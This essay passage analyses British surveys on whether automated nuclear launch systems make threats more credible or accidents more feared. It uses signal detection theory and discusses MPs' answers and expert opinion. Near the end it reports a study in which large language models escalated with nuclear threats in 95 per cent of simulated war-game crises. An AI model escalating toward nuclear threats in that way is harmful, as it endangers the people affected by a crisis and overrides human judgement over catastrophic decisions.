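In the first survey, 20 per cent of the public strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line after the automated threat, compared with 10.9 per cent after the human-controlled one. Between 42 and 47 per cent of each group still supported crossing it.

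Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of accidents could encourage people to back down. Staying behind the line would not by itself prevent a mistaken launch, but people might think that backing down would end the crisis and persuade Russia to switch the system off. They might also expect more aircraft in the air to make false alarms more likely.

The belief that Russia would carry out its threat has a more direct effect, because people can avoid that danger by not crossing the line. The researchers estimated that this belief accounted for over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. They did not report the same calculation for fear of accidents, so that fear remains a possible reason for backing down, but one without direct evidence.

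### A computer that is readier to fire

Nuclear planners want weapons that will always fire on a valid order and never without one. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* describes how these aims conflict. Weapons that launch automatically are more likely to go off inadvertently, while weapons with many safeguards are more likely to be lost to an enemy attack before anyone can use them.

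The British public seems to have expected something similar. People thought the automated system was more likely than Putin to fire if NATO crossed the line, and also more likely to fire if NATO did not. Together, these results may mean only that people expect a computer to fire more readily, though the second result, about accidental launches, looks on its own like a judgement that computers are bad at the job.

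Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by describing both how well a detector tells two situations apart and how readily it responds. If someone makes a smoke alarm more sensitive, it will catch more fires and also react to more burnt toast, but it may be no worse than before at telling the two apart.

The usual measure of how well a detector tells situations apart is called *d′* ("d-prime"). Here it would be:

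*d′* = *z*(chance of launch if NATO crosses the line) − *z*(chance of launch if it does not)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. A system that is equally likely to fire in both situations has a *d′* of 0. A higher score means the system distinguishes them better.

Suppose, using invented starting figures, that people expect a human leader to fire 50 per cent of the time if NATO crosses the line and 30 per cent of the time by mistake. Adding the differences from the first survey gives about 62 and 43 per cent for the computer. The *d′*, which measures the ability to tell a real attack from a false alarm, is 0.52 for the leader and 0.49 for the computer. People would therefore see the computer as much readier to fire but hardly worse at telling the two apart. If they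 instead put the leader's chance of a mistake at 10 per cent, the same increases would reduce *d′* more noticeably, from 1.28 to 1.05. The 13-point increase in expected mistakes could therefore mean that people see the computer as hardly worse or as noticeably worse at recognising a real attack.

The MPs' averages allow a rough calculation with real figures. The *d′* values are not from Schwartz and Horowitz's analysis:

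| MPs' average estimates | Human control | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Launch if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Launch by mistake | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| *d′* (own rough calculation) | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The two scores are almost the same, and neither of the underlying differences was statistically significant. On average, MPs saw little difference between Putin and the computer in how ready each would be to fire or how well each could tell whether NATO had attacked.

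Both scores are low, but they could be low even if MPs trusted Russia's sensors, because a leader may see clearly that NATO has crossed the line and still decide not to start a nuclear war. Many MPs presumably thought that Putin was bluffing, which would lower *d′* even if they did not doubt his radar. The calculation also treats average opinions about one crisis as if they were a detector's record over many trials, so it can illustrate the difference between readiness and judgement but cannot measure it precisely.

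Researchers could separate the two properly by asking each participant how likely the sensors are to detect a real attack, how likely they are to report one that has not happened, and how likely the leader or computer is to fire after each kind of report.

### Whether people fear the machine because it is new

People can expect more mistakes from an automated system without thinking that computers are unreliable or distrusting them because they are new. Suppose a woman thinks the sensors have a 20 per cent chance of giving a false alarm during the crisis, whoever controls the missiles, and that Putin would recognise half of false alarms as errors. She would then put the chance of a mistaken launch at 10 per cent under Putin and 20 per cent under the computer, which would launch on every alarm. If she also saw a 3 per cent chance that Putin would order a launch through some misunderstanding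 of his own, his total would rise to 13 per cent, still below the computer's.

Her reasoning matches the lesson of Petrov's story, and it would apply equally to a system that had been running for fifty years. It would also explain why people expect the computer to fire more often when NATO does cross the line, because a person who might stop a mistaken launch might also hesitate to carry out a deliberate one, and automation removes that person. Schwartz and Horowitz's own theory of nuclear threats depends on removing this hesitation. In their view, automated threats are more credible because a computer does not factor in the consequences of nuclear war unless someone programs it to.

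The result therefore supports their prediction better than their explanation, which is that novelty, recent computer errors and films make people distrust such a machine. None of their surveys varied how new the system was, told some people about a recent failure, or compared a launch computer that a human could overrule with one that nobody could stop.

Research by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider, which Horowitz cites, provides clearer evidence of distrust of a new machine. Soldiers on the ground preferred air support from crewed aircraft to air support from drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. People control these drones remotely, so the loss of human judgement cannot easily explain the preference.

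The launch system in the story was Russian, and British participants may have doubted Russian engineering or maintenance more than they doubted computers. People who distrust Putin should have been reluctant to choose him over a computer, which makes their preference for him more striking. But they may think he is ruthless and still expect him to be careful, because a mistaken launch would endanger Russia and himself. A survey about an American or British launch system, with a leader participants knew less well or liked better, would help show how far the finding applies beyond Russia.

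There is also no clear support for the claim that knowledge of AI determines whether people trust or distrust it. Schwartz and Horowitz found no consistent pattern in how the effects of automation varied with how much people thought they knew about AI. However, self-assessed knowledge is a poor test of Horowitz and Kahn's theory, because the theory holds that people with a little knowledge overrate their understanding. Researchers also usually need larger samples to compare an effect between subgroups than to detect it overall.

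Surveys could test the novelty explanation by describing the same automated system as brand new to some participants and as decades old to others. They could also vary whether the system follows fixed rules, as Dead Hand did, or learns from data, and whether an officer can cancel a launch. If distrust of novelty is the main influence, people should fear the old system much less than the new one. If people mainly worry about losing the person who could catch an error, an officer's ability to cancel a launch should reduce their fear a great deal, while the system's age should have little effect.

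### Why members of parliament saw no difference

MPs put the chance of a mistaken launch at 26.3 per cent under human control and 28.2 per cent under automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may have more faith than the public in the testing a country would do before using such a system. This is a guess, because they did not ask MPs about testing. It also assumes that MPs trust Russian testing.

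Only 117 MPs took part, so the result could be due to chance, but the sample was probably large enough to reveal an effect like the public's. MPs' average estimate of how likely Russia was to fire if NATO crossed the line was 3.6 points higher after the human-controlled nuclear threat than after the ambiguous one, and this small difference was statistically significant. If their answers about mistakes varied about as much, a difference of 13 points should have been easy to detect. The sample is still too small to establish that the true effect is exactly zero.

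The changed design could have narrowed the gap. Members of the public read only one of the two explicit threats, while MPs read both and could remember their first answers. A politician who had just put the chance of a mistake at 25 per cent might have given a similar figure again to seem consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which this kind of design gave much the same results as separate groups, with more precision. MPs also changed their answers about crossing the red line, so they were not repeating themselves throughout the survey.

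The milder wording cannot explain the difference either, because the public read the same wording in the second survey and still expected the computer to make more mistakes.

MPs may have had firmer views about Russia than the public. When the threat changed from ambiguous to explicitly nuclear, their average estimate of the chance of a launch rose from 34.3 to 38.5 or 39.1 per cent, depending on the version. The public reacted much more strongly, with the share who thought a launch more likely than not rising from 35 to 56 per cent in the first survey. The two measures differ, but they suggest that MPs were generally less responsive to the details of the threat. If so, their answers about accidents need not reflect any special trust in computers.

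MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, but their average estimate of the likelihood of a launch did not detectably change. The change in support was small on the full seven-point scale, at 0.18 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have found it easier to justify a retreat to voters if they could blame an unprecedented machine. Or they may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated system, because the technology was new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the second explanation to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite.

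The wager explains why MPs treated the two threats differently only if MPs also dislike unknown odds. If nuclear war is so terrible that any real chance of it justifies backing down, then a 38.5 per cent chance under Putin is reason enough. Many people would rather bet on a coin toss than on a contest between two strangers, even if they think each stranger is equally likely to win. An MP might likewise find a 39 per cent chance of launch less alarming under a known leader than under a machine whose behaviour she cannot predict.

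If that is what happened, MPs distrusted the new technology in a way that asking for a single percentage could not detect. Researchers could check by asking for a range as well. An MP might answer "between 30 and 50 per cent" for Putin and "between 5 and 80" for the computer. The midpoints are nearly the same, but the MP might be far more wary of the computer.

### Experts on AI and accidental escalation

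Experts seem to worry about nuclear automation, although the MPs' answers might suggest that better-informed people worry less about it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a 2021 survey by Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt, in which a large majority of the 85 experts from around the world thought that emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

That question was broader than the one in the British surveys. Escalation can be inadvertent without any malfunction, for example if AI speeds up a conventional war so much that leaders have no time to think, or if better surveillance leads a country to believe that its missiles will soon be vulnerable. An expert could fear both and still think that a launch computer would read its sensors correctly. The survey's results are nonetheless hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge of the subject generally makes people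 comfortable with nuclear automation, although it was not an experiment and 85 people cannot represent every kind of nuclear expertise. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves note that the average MP is far from being a nuclear expert.

Engineers also have a reason for doubt that does not depend on the technology being new. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues for excluding AI from the most critical nuclear systems because nobody can assure it, meaning show in advance that it will be safe and reliable enough. It recommends simpler designs that use as little software as possible where hardware is easier to assure. If this is right, the public's fear of mistakes is sensible, and faith in testing would be misplaced even among people who know how armed forces test their weapons.

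Horowitz partly agrees that AI is difficult to validate, but he notes that this difficulty is a major obstacle to the American military adopting it. The weakness that would make an AI launch system unsafe is therefore also a reason for a cautious military not to build one. He expects countries that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be the most cautious. Countries without that confidence, perhaps including North Korea and Pakistan, may find automation more tempting. On this argument, the overall risk depends on both how unreliable the system is and which governments would accept it.

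All three British surveys also took place before Kenneth Payne's study of AI in nuclear crises was widely reported. According to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the study put three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, through a simulated war game, and they escalated by threatening nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the study attracted attention because it matched an old cultural narrative, and that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts people from more realistic threats.

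A nuclear threat in a war game is not a launch, nor is it a mistake in Schwartz and Horowitz's sense, because a model may read the situation correctly and still escalate. People who remember the headlines might therefore think a launch more likely whether or not NATO crosses the line, even if they think no worse of the computer's ability to identify an attack. A new survey with questions only about "mistakes" could easily record this as a loss of confidence in the technology's accuracy.
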